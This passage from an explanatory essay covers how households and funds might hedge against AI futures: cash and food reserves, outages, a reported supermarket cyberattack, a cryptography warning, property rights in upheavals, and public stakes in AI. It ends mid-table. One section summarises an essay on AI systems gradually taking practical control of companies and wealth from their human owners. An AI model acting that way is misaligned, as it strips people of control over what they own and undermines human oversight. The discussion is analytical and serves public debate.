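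Minerals could become scarce for a while if robots, chips and power lines require huge amounts of metal, because a new mine usually takes more than a decade to open. Bridgewater notes that technology companies are already bidding up critical inputs for AI, which makes the businesses that produce them more valuable. But high prices encourage new supply and substitutes. The price of lithium in China rose roughly tenfold between late 2020 and late 2022, then fell by more than 80 percent within about two years. AI could shorten that cycle by finding deposits and inventing substitutes.

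Sites that already have a large power connection are scarce now because new connections can take years. Aschenbrenner forecast in 2024 that power, more than chips, would limit the American build-out, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Philipp Dubach's review of his forecasts from that year. The review finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. That is some reason to take the letter seriously on power supply, but less reason to trust it on city land, which depends heavily on what local politicians allow people to build.

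The advantage of a powered site may not last. Educating Silicon predicts that power plants, chip factories and other things AI needs early on will become extremely valuable for a short time, then fall sharply in value when AI builds better replacements. An owner would have to sell at the right moment, and land is slow to sell. In an AI bust, a site whose only likely tenant was a data center could lose most of its value even if its price had never spiked.

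Aschenbrenner and Educating Silicon both favor historical objects, because robots can't make more originals. The letter calls the Mona Lisa perhaps the best asset to buy and hold, though France won't sell it. Most households can't afford such things, and the price of a lesser painting depends on what rich people like at the time.

### The assets in the six futures

Most of the entries below depend on how far real yields move and who still has an income.

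| Future | Long inflation-protected bonds | Short government bonds | Fixed-rate mortgage, for the borrower | Gold | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | Pay as promised | Modest return | Usually costs more than safe savings earn | No income; price unpredictable | Rent rises slowly |
| AI bust | Probably gain, but may fall first if investors need cash | Hold their value | Dangerous after a job loss; people still in work can often refinance | May fall at first, then recover | Probably falls, data-center sites most |
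| Boom, wages holding | Lose heavily if real yields jump | Small loss, then higher returns | Gains, and payments are easy to meet | Higher yields hurt; richer buyers help | Best locations gain; buildings get cheaper |
| Boom, wages falling | Lose if real yields jump; gain if frightened savers push yields down | Small loss or gain, and available when pay stops | Gains if real yields jump, but only for people who can keep paying | As in the other boom | Depends on whether the owners of AI want that location |
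| Political rupture | Government may not pay | Government may not pay | Inflation may shrink the debt, or the lender may still collect | Can be valuable if the owner keeps it and finds a buyer | Impossible to move, and easy to tax or seize |
| Human catastrophe | Worthless | Worthless | Irrelevant | Worthless | Worthless |

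## Reserves of cash, food, energy and shelter

Shares, bonds and land protect a household only if it can sell them at a reasonable price and spend the money. Reserves are for times when it can't. If pay stops during a market fall, a household with cash can avoid selling its shares at low prices. If a bank's systems fail, the household can still buy food with banknotes. If the shops are empty, stored food is more useful than shares or cash.

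### Cash for a long job search

In 2025, the typical unemployed American had been looking for work for about ten weeks. The average was about 24 weeks, because a minority search for much longer, and it reached about 40 weeks in 2011, after the financial crisis. Most of those people could eventually return to the kind of work they knew, but a translator replaced by AI may have to train for a new occupation while many other people are doing the same.

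Most American states pay unemployment benefit for up to 26 weeks, often at around half of former pay. The household that earns and spends $40,000 a year would receive about $10,000. The table shows how much cash the household would need on top of the benefit. The mortgage is $12,000 a year in both columns.

| Length of job search | Spending stays at $40,000 a year | Spending falls to $34,000 a year |
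|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $5,000 | $3,500 |
| 6 months | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| 12 months | $30,000 | $24,000 |
| 24 months | $70,000 | $58,000 |

Financial advisers commonly suggest a reserve of three to six months' spending, which in this case is $10,000 to $20,000. Together with the unemployment benefit, that covers a job search of six to nine months. Someone who fears a full year without work needs closer to $30,000.

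If shares earn 3 percentage points a year more than cash, keeping $30,000 in cash costs the household $900 in an average year. In return, it has the full $30,000 if one of its earners loses their job in an AI bust. The same money in shares would be worth $18,000 after a 40 percent fall. To raise $30,000 then, the household would have to sell shares that were worth $50,000 before the fall, and it would miss any recovery in their price.

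This household has $200,000, so it could survive a badly timed sale and might reasonably keep less than $30,000 in cash. A household with only $40,000 needs the protection much more. In a boom with falling wages, forced sales matter less because shares have probably risen, but lost pay may never come back, and an ordinary cash reserve can't replace it.

### Bank deposits, Treasury bills and notes

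American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per person at each bank. The limit is £120,000 in Britain and €100,000 in the European Union. A $30,000 reserve is below all three, though a couple who have just sold a house could exceed them. The insurance pays only when a bank fails, usually within days in the United States, so it doesn't help when the bank's website is down or a thief empties an account. American law makes the bank bear most of the loss from an unauthorized electronic transfer if the customer reports it quickly, but customers who are tricked into sending the money themselves often get nothing back.

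Treasury bills are government debts that mature within a year, so rising yields barely lower their price, and the government guarantees repayment of any amount. But selling them early requires a working market, a broker and a bank account to receive the money, so they can't provide cash during a payment outage. Money-market funds hold similar assets and usually pay out within a day, but the Reserve Primary Fund, a large American fund, stopped withdrawals in September 2008. Its investors got back about 99 cents on the dollar, though some of the money took more than a year to arrive.

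Cash can be spent without a bank, but it earns no interest. If inflation is 2.2 percent, $1,500 in a drawer loses about $33 of purchasing power in the first year and about $290 over ten years. A fire or burglary could take all of it, and many American home insurance policies pay only about $200 for stolen cash. It therefore makes sense to keep only enough cash for the days or weeks when no other form of payment works, and to hold the rest of the reserve in insured accounts and Treasury bills.

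### How long payments might stop

Technical failures have usually been short. A fault at the telecoms company Rogers stopped debit card payments across much of Canada for about a day in July 2022, and the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 was mostly over by the next morning. Bank closures ordered by governments have lasted longer. Cyprus shut its banks for nearly two weeks in 2013, and Greece shut its banks for three weeks in 2015, when people could withdraw only €60 a day.

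The example household spends about $540 a week apart from its mortgage. If half of that goes on bills that can wait, the household needs about $270 a week for food, fuel and medicine. Two weeks would take $540 and four weeks nearly $1,100, so $1,500 in small notes leaves some room for higher prices and shops that can't give change. In a Vox article, preparedness adviser Ellis suggests keeping $500 to $1,000 in a ready-to-grab bag.

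People can also manage without banks for longer than these sums suggest. A strike closed most Irish banks for about six months in 1970, and customers went on paying one another with checks that nobody could cash until the strike ended. That worked because shopkeepers and publicans knew which customers they could trust to pay. A supermarket chain is less likely to extend credit, especially if its own computers are down.

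In 2026, officials worried about bank outages because AI had become much better at finding software flaws. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model prompted an urgent meeting on 7 April between bank chiefs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell. In May, the European Central Bank told banks to fix their technology faster, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). ING's technology chief, Daniele Tonella, reportedly said that AI was forcing banks to overhaul their defenses (PYMNTS, *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks*, 2026).

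Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covers an August open letter in which more than 100 companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some signatories sell AI and security services and would profit if customers heeded the warning. Households can still reasonably expect more attacks, but they can learn little from such warnings about how long an outage might last.

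### The supermarket attack and Stuhlmüller's checklist

On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers remotely triggered the defrost function of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) cites a French broadcaster's count of about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores. *Hackers Turn Hundreds Of French Supermarket Fridges Into Ovens* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the owner of Intermarché put its own total at about 150, and that Carrefour and Monoprix also reported disruption. Some units heated up to 50°C, spoiling food and starting fires. Intermarché's chief executive estimated the losses at tens of millions of euros in a single day.

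The broadcaster reported that the attackers had targeted old software on controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss, which had not confirmed this. Researchers at the security firm Claroty had already shown that someone who hijacked a Danfoss controller could switch off the cooling while staff still saw normal temperatures. They found more than 2,700 of the controllers exposed to the internet. Nobody has established whether the attackers used the flaws Claroty found.

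No one has confirmed that AI played a part in the attack. Landymore (2026), in *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping*, guesses that the attackers probably used it to some degree because so many programmers do.

Soon after the attack, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who heads the AI company Elicit, posted a checklist for cyberattacks that might disable banks, power grids and the internet. It recommends enough cash for a few weeks of spending, weeks of water and food, and a hand-cranked radio. It also includes a battery, a generator and solar panels for power, and a terminal for Starlink, the satellite internet service.

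The French attack is good evidence for storing the food on this list. Rival chains lost their chilled stock on the same night, apparently because they had bought equipment from the same supplier, so a household can't always count on another shop nearby. But tins and dry goods survived, and most French supermarkets were unaffected. The attack didn't stop payments or cut off anyone's power, so it is weak evidence for keeping the other reserves on the list.

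### Official advice and the price of a kit

Governments were giving similar advice before the attack. On its Prepare website, the British government suggests food that needs no cooking, a tin opener, a torch, a power bank, a battery or wind-up radio, and a first-aid kit. It recommends at least 2.5 to 3 liters of drinking water per person a day, or 10 liters to include cooking and washing. The European Commission wants households to be able to manage alone for 72 hours. Sweden asks for a week, and Germany ideally for ten days. The Dutch central bank suggests keeping €70 in cash per adult and €30 per child for three days. For two adults and a child, that is about €400 a week, so the household's $1,500 would last about three weeks.

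A basic kit for three people for two weeks might cost about $550 at American prices. The figures are rough estimates.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 42 gallons of tap water in refillable containers | $100 |
| Tins, rice, oats and other food that keeps | $250 |
| Camping stove and fuel | $50 |
| Torches, batteries and a wind-up radio | $60 |
| Power bank for phones | $40 |
| First-aid kit and basic medicines | $50 |

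The water weighs about 160 kilograms, so a household in a small flat might store less. Food is cheap to store if people buy what they normally eat, use the oldest first and replace what they eat. The only cost is then the return they could have earned by investing the $250, perhaps $8 a year. Survival rations that nobody wants to eat are more likely to be wasted. Gasoline for a generator goes stale within months.

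Power and communications cost much more. A refrigerator uses roughly a kilowatt-hour a day, about as much as a $500 battery holds. National Geographic quotes a prepper whose solar generator cost about $4,000. Satellite internet cost about $500 for the equipment and $50 a month in late 2025, according to The Greek Courier (2025), and owners could pause the plan until they needed it. It helps when local networks fail, which SANS Internet Storm Center attributes partly to mobile towers' limited backup power. But the terminal needs electricity too, and it can't reach a bank whose systems are down.

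As an extreme example, an article reprinted by Huxiu describes an AI researcher who planned a home-made shelter against engineered diseases, with three years of food, for under $10,000. A Sweden-based entrepreneur was selling a ready-made one for $39,000. Such a shelter is useful only in the narrow range of futures where a pandemic is terrible but leaves the people inside a livable world to return to.

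*When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on preparations that help in many kinds of emergency. The security researcher lcamtuf, quoted by Belshaw in *'Prepper' philosophy*, similarly advises beginners who want body armor and night-vision goggles to buy a fire extinguisher and some bottled water instead, and save the rest of the money. This seems right for most households, because they are far more likely to face a job loss or a storm than the collapse of the power grid.

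### The cryptography warning and bank accounts

On 2 December 2026, three American agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, but said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). That day, the National Security Agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics meant to withstand quantum computers.

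Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods, and they said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. Both will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, remains confident in its post-quantum standards but wants organizations to adopt them much faster.

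On 8 December, Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the flaw was in a weaker version of this widely used encryption method. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the research did not break RSA-2048, an encryption standard used in online finance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) notes that the finding does not show that Bitcoin or bank transactions have been breached.

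The official messages seemed to conflict, because the NSA also called the discoveries "a significant threat", as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out. One possible explanation is that spies can record encrypted messages now and decode them years later, which matters a great deal for military secrets but very little for past grocery payments.

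The warning is no reason for bank customers to empty their accounts. A deposit is a debt the bank owes and records in its own books. If criminals broke the encryption on its website, the bank could close the site, check customers' identities in person and try to reverse fraudulent transfers. Customers might lose access for a while, and some might have to fight for a refund, but the bank would still owe them their money. A second account at another bank, some cash and a recent printed statement would cover most of that risk. Banks could also cause outages if they rush to replace their encryption.

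Bitcoin is more exposed because it has no bank behind it. Owners authorize payments with elliptic-curve signatures, and anyone who worked out an owner's private key could take the coins permanently. There is no public evidence that the findings make this possible. Bitcoin's developers could adopt post-quantum signatures, but users would have to agree on the change, and owners would have to move their coins to new addresses.

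Bitcoin fell about 15 percent in a day to around $51,000 on 3 December, and was at about $43,300 two days later, even though nobody had shown that any coins were at risk. A $10,000 emergency fund kept in bitcoin would have shrunk to about $7,200 over those three days.

### Owning a home and producing electricity

Some reserves, such as housing, are things a household would have to pay for anyway. In *Owner-Occupied Housing as a Hedge Against Rent Risk* (2005), the economists Todd Sinai and Nicholas Souleles argue that people worry about falling house prices but overlook the risk of renting. Tenants don't know what rent they will pay in ten years, whereas owners have already bought their future housing and face the market price only when they sell. A home is a better hedge the longer its owner expects to stay. Sinai and Souleles found that Americans were more likely to own in places where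 rents fluctuated more, and that homes there cost more relative to rents, so buyers pay something for the protection.

Suppose a tenant pays $14,000 a year in rent, and rents rise 4 percentage points faster than inflation for ten years. The rent would reach about $20,700 a year in today's money, and a household whose pay is falling would struggle to cover the extra $6,700. An owner avoids the rent increase, though property taxes, insurance and repairs can still go up. In an AI bust, rents might fall, which would help the tenant, while the owner would keep paying the same mortgage.

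A home also ties up a lot of money in one place. If the example household's home is worth $300,000, its share after the mortgage is $150,000. A 30 percent fall in the home's price, which could happen if a large local employer replaced its staff with AI, would reduce that share by $90,000. The household can't sell part of the home to pay for groceries. If it has to move for work, the loss matters less when homes in the new town have also become cheaper.

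Solar panels protect against expensive electricity in the same way. Suppose a $20,000 system produces 9,000 kilowatt-hours a year for 25 years, and each kilowatt-hour saves the household 18 cents. The system saves $1,620 a year, a return of about 6 percent after inflation. If data centers push up demand and the price doubles, the return rises to about 16 percent. If AI makes power cheap and the price halves, the household barely gets its money back. Returns are lower where the power company pays less for surplus electricity than it charges.

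Most home solar systems switch off when the grid fails, to protect repair crews, unless the owner has paid for a battery and suitable controls. A household could therefore spend $20,000 on panels and still have no power in a blackout. Jeff Kaufman's doubt about buying panels, that the family can't get the money back out, matters most for people who may soon lose their pay. The example household could instead keep $30,000 in cash and Treasury bills and buy the $550 kit. In a year when nothing goes wrong, that would cost it roughly $1,000, or 2.5 percent of its spending, mostly in returns it could have expected from shares.

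## Political upheaval and whether ownership would be respected

Apart from its home and supplies, most of what the example household owns exists as entries in the computers of a broker and a bank. These entries have value because a court would order the company, bank or government behind them to pay, and officials would enforce the order. Every financial hedge depends on this, so if whoever holds power stops honoring the claims, the hedge fails however well its owner predicted AI.

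Ownership can fail in at least six ways, which hurt different holdings first.

| What happens | Suffers first | More likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy taxation | Land, houses and large accounts at home, which officials can easily find and value | Holdings too small to tax |
| Nationalisation of AI firms | Shares in those firms, then funds that own a lot of them | Shares in other industries |
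| Capital controls | Bank deposits, especially in foreign currency | Homes, goods and assets already abroad |
| War between states | Assets in an enemy country, then government bonds if inflation follows | Assets in neutral countries |
| Rule by a small group | Companies and land whose owners are rivals or lack connections | The property of the group's allies |
| AI systems that no longer answer to owners | Shareholders' votes, then their dividends | Things the household uses itself |

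### Taxes, takeovers and frozen accounts

Several governments have imposed capital levies, one-off taxes on what people own. Japan's levy of 1946 began at 25 percent on fortunes above 100,000 yen and rose to 90 percent on the largest. The government had already frozen bank deposits, so owners couldn't easily move their money out of reach. West Germany's levy of 1952 took half of the net wealth people had held in 1948, but let them pay over about thirty years. Under those terms, a household with $200,000 would owe roughly $3,300 a year plus interest. If its savings returned 3.5 percent, they would earn $7,000 a year, so it could probably pay without selling much.

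West Germans with money in the bank lost most of it in the currency reform of 1948, when 100 old marks in a savings account became 6.50 new ones. People who owned shares or land kept their claim on real assets. German bonds had already become worthless in the hyperinflation of 1922 and 1923, as the trade publication Investment Officer noted in March 2026. *The Long-Horizon Returns of Stocks, Bonds, and Bills* (Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty, 2021) found a similar pattern in records from 38 developed countries. It estimated the chance of losing purchasing power over thirty years at 13 percent for domestic shares, 27 percent for government bonds and 37 percent for short-term bills.

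How much shareholders lose in a nationalisation depends on the compensation. When Britain nationalised its railways in 1948, shareholders received government bonds paying 3 percent. Prices doubled over the next twenty years, which halved what those payments could buy. Shareholders in Northern Rock, a bank that Britain nationalised in 2008, got nothing. If AI firms made up 30 percent of the household's $200,000 portfolio and a government nationalised them at half their market value, the household would lose $30,000. The translator who had bought extra AI shares would lose more and might also be out of work.

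Governments can force people to give up gold too. In 1933 the United States made its citizens hand in most of their gold for $20.67 an ounce. It raised the official price to $35 the following year, so people who had obeyed missed a 69 percent gain.

Capital controls stop people from moving money out of a country or, in severe cases, out of a bank. Argentina limited withdrawals in December 2001 and then converted dollar deposits into pesos at 1.40 to the dollar. By mid-2002 a dollar cost about 3.60 pesos, so a deposit of $10,000 was worth less than $4,000. Depositors had chosen dollars to protect themselves from this sort of crisis, but the government could convert their deposits because they were in Argentine banks. Some depositors later recovered part of the difference in court.

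### War and revolution

When war broke out in 1914, every major European stock exchange closed, according to Investment Office. Most reopened, but owners can also lose assets in wartime because of their nationality. Białkowski and Ronn (2014) point out in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse* that investors from the Allied countries lost their holdings in Germany and the countries it occupied as each state entered the Second World War.

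Something similar happened in Russia in 2022, mainly to foreign investors. After the invasion of Ukraine, they could not sell their Russian shares, and index providers valued the shares at practically zero. Investment Officer lists 2022 as a total wipeout of the Russian market, but Russian residents were trading again within about a month.

In the communist revolutions, domestic owners lost everything too. About 425 companies traded in St Petersburg between 1865 and 1917, according to Investment Office. The exchange closed in August 1914, reopened briefly in 1917, then stayed shut for 75 years. Shanghai's exchange closed when Japanese forces arrived in December 1941, resumed trading in 1946, and closed again from 1949 until December 1990.

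In *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2024*, Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2024) treat the Russian and Chinese revolutions as total losses for shareholders and bondholders. They add that some owners of Chinese companies may have salvaged part of their money because the companies had assets in Hong Kong or Taiwan. Foreigners could still trade the old Russian bonds in London and Paris. Some of them eventually received compensation, but so late that they had lost about 99 percent of the bonds' original value.

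Investors can lose nearly as much without a revolution. Japanese shares lost 98 percent of their value between 1945 and 1949, according to BloombergQuint's *Blame WWII, But Emerging Markets Have Underperformed Since 1900*. Unlike Russian owners after the revolution, however, Japanese owners still had their shares when the economy recovered.

At the start of 1900, Russia made up 5.9 percent of the world's stock-market value and China 0.34 percent. An investor who spread the equivalent of $200,000 across all markets in proportion to their value would have had about $12,500 in the two countries together. The United States now makes up about 62 percent of the world market, according to Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, so $200,000 invested the same way would put about $124,000 there.

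Share prices give little warning of which markets will disappear. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a summary of research by Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann, reports that markets that closed for good had fallen by 27 percent in the year before, compared with 16 percent for markets that closed and later recovered. Ordinary crashes are often worse than either. Dimson and colleagues compared an index of geopolitical threats with world share returns over the following month and year, and found no relationship. A household that waits for a clear sign before moving its savings will probably move them too late or in response to a false alarm.

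### How survivorship inflates past returns

Savers usually see the history of markets that are still open, above all the American one. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) reports that American share prices rose by 4.3 percent a year after inflation between 1921 and 1996. The median for the other countries in the 39-country study was 0.8 percent. Over 75 years, $100 grows to about $2,350 at the first rate and $182 at the second. Both figures leave out dividends, so they understate what shareholders earned.

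The effect of missing markets on a worldwide portfolio is much smaller. In the earlier version, an index that counted each market only since its last interruption returned 5.35 percent a year from 1921 to 1995. When Jorion and Goetzmann added the failed markets and assumed that each lost half its value, the return was 4.74 percent. Over 75 years, $100 grows to about $5,000 at the first rate and about $3,200 at the second, so a saver who relied on the survivors' record would expect over 50 percent more than investors really earned.

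Researchers disagree about how much of an investment to write off when a market fails. Jorion and Goetzmann raised the assumed loss to 75 percent in the final version of their paper. Białkowski and Ronn consider even that far too low and count a failed market as a total loss. They do the same for Germany in 1933, Austria in 1938 and France in 1940, where exchanges survived but the regime could take everything from anyone it chose to persecute. They accept that this overstates the loss for investors as a whole, since many kept their property. But they identify a real gap in the statistics, because a German share index after 1933 measures prices and leaves out the losses of Jewish owners whose shares the state took.

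Dimson and colleagues follow 23 stock markets from 1900. Twenty-one have continuous histories, and investors in the other two lost everything. Two total losses in roughly 2,700 years of combined trading suggest a risk of 0.07 percent a year, or about 2 percent over thirty years. This is probably too low, because communist governments also seized companies in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, which are not among the 23. Large but partial losses are more common. Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2022), in *Stocks for the long run?*, estimate a 12 percent chance that a diversified investor loses money after inflation over thirty years.

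None of these records covers a period when the economy could do without most human workers. They are a reasonable guide to familiar wars, levies and revolutions, but a poor guide to how a government would act if it no longer needed its citizens' labor.

### The range in which a small shareholding matters

The blog post *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* prompted a discussion of how long small investments would keep their value. One commenter thought a person's stake in the stock market when growth takes off might determine their share of the universe's resources for millions of years. The author replied that this would require power to be concentrated to exactly the right degree.

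Investing $7,500 instead of spending it on a trip to Italy will make a lasting difference to a family only if power is concentrated enough to shut billions of people out of a meaningful share permanently. Otherwise, voters will redistribute the gains, and the family that took the trip will receive much the same as the family that invested. But if power is too concentrated, the people with the largest holdings can take the small ones. The author considers it highly unlikely that starting with $107,500 instead of $100,000, or even with $300,000, would measurably change what a family's descendants control outside the solar system.

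This argument is convincing for ownership of galaxies, but less so for savings meant to cover everyday expenses. In the boom with falling wages, the household needs its savings to last thirty-five years. Many countries already fall within the supposedly narrow range, since their billionaires and pensioners own shares in the same companies and rely on the same courts. The risk that small owners would lose their savings is still a reason to save somewhat less. In the earlier calculation with mixed odds, a dollar saved was worth 0.88 times as much as a dollar spent. If small owners lost everything in a quarter of the booms with falling wages, that figure would drop to 0.81.

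*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three reasons why superintelligence would concentrate power. Human labor would soon become worthless. Whoever could spend the most on running AI would have better thinking at their disposal than anyone else. And an army of machines, or even a whole economy, could in principle obey one person, whereas past rulers needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials.

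The best reply is that powerful people need secure property too. The owners of AI companies would hold much of their wealth as shares, and a court that lets them take a pensioner's shares might let a rival take theirs. The revolutionaries of 1917 and 1949 had no such interest, since they wanted to abolish private ownership of companies. But Germany in 1918 and South Africa in 1994 changed their systems of government without a general seizure of companies. Portugal's revolution of 1974 was an intermediate case, in which the new government nationalised the banks and closed the stock market for almost three years, yet Portugal is one of the 21 countries with a continuous record.

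But rulers can protect their friends' property without protecting everyone's. Russia broke up the oil company Yukos after its main owner fell out with the Kremlin, and small shareholders, who had no part in the dispute, received nothing when the company was liquidated in 2007. The Russian market as a whole roughly quadrupled between the end of 2003 and the end of 2007, so a broad Russian fund would have protected them much better than a large stake in one politically exposed company.

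Insiders can also take wealth from other shareholders without seizing their shares. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and its directors issue themselves 900 million more for almost nothing. A household that owned 0.001% of the company now owns 0.0001%, even though it still has all its shares. Courts in most rich countries would stop this today, so the household's protection depends more on the courts' independence than on the wording of its legal title.

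### Owners who lose control of what they own

Owners could also lose power without anyone seizing their property. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay on the website beren.io, considers a peaceful future in which humanity starts out owning all the capital and lives off the work of AI, and compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics at a time when the need for huge investments should have favored them. Within 100 to 200 years they had little power left, even in countries where no one took their land.

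The essay attributes much of this to changes in what counted as capital. Factories and railways earned more than farms, and their founders could start with one small loan and reinvest the profits. Landowners who invested in existing businesses missed most of the growth, and index funds, which also buy existing businesses, have the same weakness today.

Owners also knew too little to charge the full value of what they supplied. A landlord could predict that a plot would earn a farmer $10,000 above his costs, and demand nearly all of it as rent. Only the industrialist knew if a factory on that plot would earn $100,000, and competition between landlords kept the rent low anyway. AI systems that could keep money would gain in the same way wherever human investors misjudged what the systems could do.

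Finally, shareholders know less than managers and have less time. Someone with tiny stakes in thousands of companies can hardly supervise any of them. The essay predicts that this will get worse when AI systems that are faster and smarter than their owners run the companies, so humans could lose practical control of what they still legally own.

A small leak adds up. If human owners keep a fraction $k$ of their share of the economy each time it doubles, then after $n$ doublings their share is $k^n$ and their wealth has multiplied by

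$$(2k)^n$$

With $k$ = 0.9, ten doublings reduce the human share to 35 percent but make the owners 357 times as rich. With $k$ = 0.5, their share falls to about 0.1 percent and their wealth is unchanged. With any lower $k$, they get poorer. The essay accepts that humans could live much better than today while their share approaches zero. A household mainly needs to pay its bills, so its hedge could still work after it lost influence. The danger is that $k$ would then depend on systems the owners no longer control.

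The aristocracy's decline also had political causes that the comparison plays down. Voters and governments chose to raise Britain's top rate of tax on inherited estates from 8 percent in 1894 to 80 percent in 1949. And AI systems, unlike factory owners, have no legal right to own property under current law. The essay itself argues that there is little commercial reason to build fully independent AI agents and that humanity should prevent them from arising. It also predicts that human political power will outlast human economic power, so governments could keep distributing part of the surplus. L Rudolf L worries instead that today's owners will keep their lead. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* traces this to everybody having equally good AI investment advisers and so earning the same return. These two outcomes can't both happen in full, but either would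 leave people without savings dependent on political decisions.

### Holding assets in several countries

A worldwide index fund typically costs 0.1 or 0.2 percent a year, or $200 to $400 on $200,000, and almost anyone with a brokerage account can buy one. It limits the damage if a single foreign government seizes companies. It protects less against trouble in the United States, where 62 percent of the fund is invested. Holding fewer American shares would reduce that risk, but it would also reduce the household's stake in the companies most likely to profit from AI.

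The fund doesn't protect owners from their own government. One government order can cut an American off from all the Japanese and French shares they hold with an American broker. Keeping some of the money in an account abroad helps but takes more effort. Americans must report foreign accounts that total more than $10,000, and many foreign banks turn them away. Tax advice may also cost several hundred dollars a year, which is a lot for someone protecting $20,000.

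A government can still make its residents hand over savings held abroad. During the Second World War, Britain required owners of many American shares to surrender them and paid in sterling, because it needed the dollars. An account abroad also carries the kind of risks that foreign investors in Russia faced in 2022. Foreign savings are most useful to people who could move to the country where they are held. For the example household, $20,000 would cover six months' spending in a new country, but it would be much less useful if nobody in the family could get a visa.

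### Citizenship in a country that controls AI

If a few countries collect most of AI's profits, their governments may share those profits only with their own citizens. Todd therefore suggests obtaining citizenship in a country likely to control that wealth, such as the United States or a close ally, and immigrating before AI progress speeds up. Moving early makes sense because countries admit many immigrants for their work and may stop when they no longer need it.

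Few savers can afford the American investor visa, which requires an investment of at least $800,000, four times the example household's savings. People who qualify through a family member or employer pay far less, but they usually need five years of permanent residence before they can apply for citizenship. They also take on American tax obligations, which continue even if they move away. Someone with an Irish grandparent can often become an Irish citizen for a few hundred euros, which brings the right to live anywhere in the European Union but no claim on American AI companies.

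Suppose a family of three thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the United States will pay each citizen an AI dividend of $10,000 a year. Citizenship would then be worth an average of $3,000 a year to the family, and more if the dividend came when wages had collapsed. People who are already citizens have this protection for free. For others, it could justify finishing an application already under way, but hardly giving up good jobs and friends to move. The leading AI country might also be a target in a war, or the place where a small group has the most to gain by taking over.

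### Public stakes in AI and transfers

Households could also have a claim on AI's profits through politics. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital. With a universal basic income, the government taxes the owners and pays everyone cash, so citizens' only control over the capital is through their votes. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares, so it can vote on how companies behave and keeps receiving dividends if those companies move abroad. With universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves, though the law might stop them from selling.

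In the most extreme version, each citizen would own some equipment with a switch to shut it down. Workers today can threaten to stop production by striking, and the switches would let people without jobs make a similar threat. Trammell and Ho present this mainly to illustrate the principle, and acknowledge that giving people ways to destroy vital infrastructure would be very dangerous if done badly.

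More control may be worth having because promised cash payments depend on the government's willingness to keep making them. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, since nearly every developed country already supports people whose labor has little market value, especially the old. But the old are a favorable case, because they vote in large numbers and most workers expect to join them.

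A public fund could also buy into private firms, which Trammell and Ho note may be open only to large investors. The fund would cost existing shareholders money, though not much for most families. Suppose American companies outside finance, worth about $77 trillion, had to issue enough new shares to give every American an equal part of a 10 percent stake. Each person would receive shares worth about $22,500. A family of three with $200,000 in these companies would lose $20,000 to dilution and gain about $67,500. Only a family of three with more than about $675,000 invested would lose overall.

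Public and private claims tend to fail under different governments. A popular movement might tax shareholders heavily and raise the public dividend, while a small ruling group might cancel that dividend and leave shares alone. A household is therefore safer with some of both than with only one, although a tyrant or a war could destroy both.

Households can't buy a public dividend in advance. They can vote or campaign for one, which takes only time but rarely decides the result. Even an established dividend can shrink. Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and legislators set the amount each year. It fell from $1,702 a person in 2024 to $1,000 in 2025.

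## How foundations, pension funds and sovereign funds can hedge

A pension fund, an endowment, a sovereign fund and a charitable foundation could own the same shares and bonds and still have reason to hedge against different outcomes. A pension fund that owes a retired teacher $30,000 a year can't pay less after a bad year, although the state fund behind Alaska's dividend can. An endowment, such as a university's, has to support spending every year, though it can cut that spending if it must. A sovereign fund helps pay for government spending, so it matters whether the fund loses money just as tax revenue falls. A charitable foundation may need more money as the problem it works on gets worse.

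### Pension promises and long bonds

Pension promises are long-term debts, so their present value falls when real yields rise. To secure an inflation-adjusted payment of $100 in ten years, a pension fund needed about $112 of inflation-protected bonds in mid-2021, when the 10-year real yield was −1.1 percent (Thiagarajan, Im and colleagues, 2026, *Structural rise in real interest rates*). In early December 2026, when the yield was 2.93 percent, the fund needed about $75.

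Suppose a fund has assets of 90 and owes inflation-adjusted pensions worth 100 today, all due in twenty years. Real yields are 3 percent. The table shows three ways to invest the 90. In one scenario, yields rise to 5 percent and shares fall by 20 percent. In the other, an AI bust causes shares to fall by 40 percent and yields to fall to 1 percent.

| How the fund invests its 90 | Yields rise to 5%: promises worth 68 | AI bust, yields fall to 1%: promises worth 148 |
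|---|---|---|
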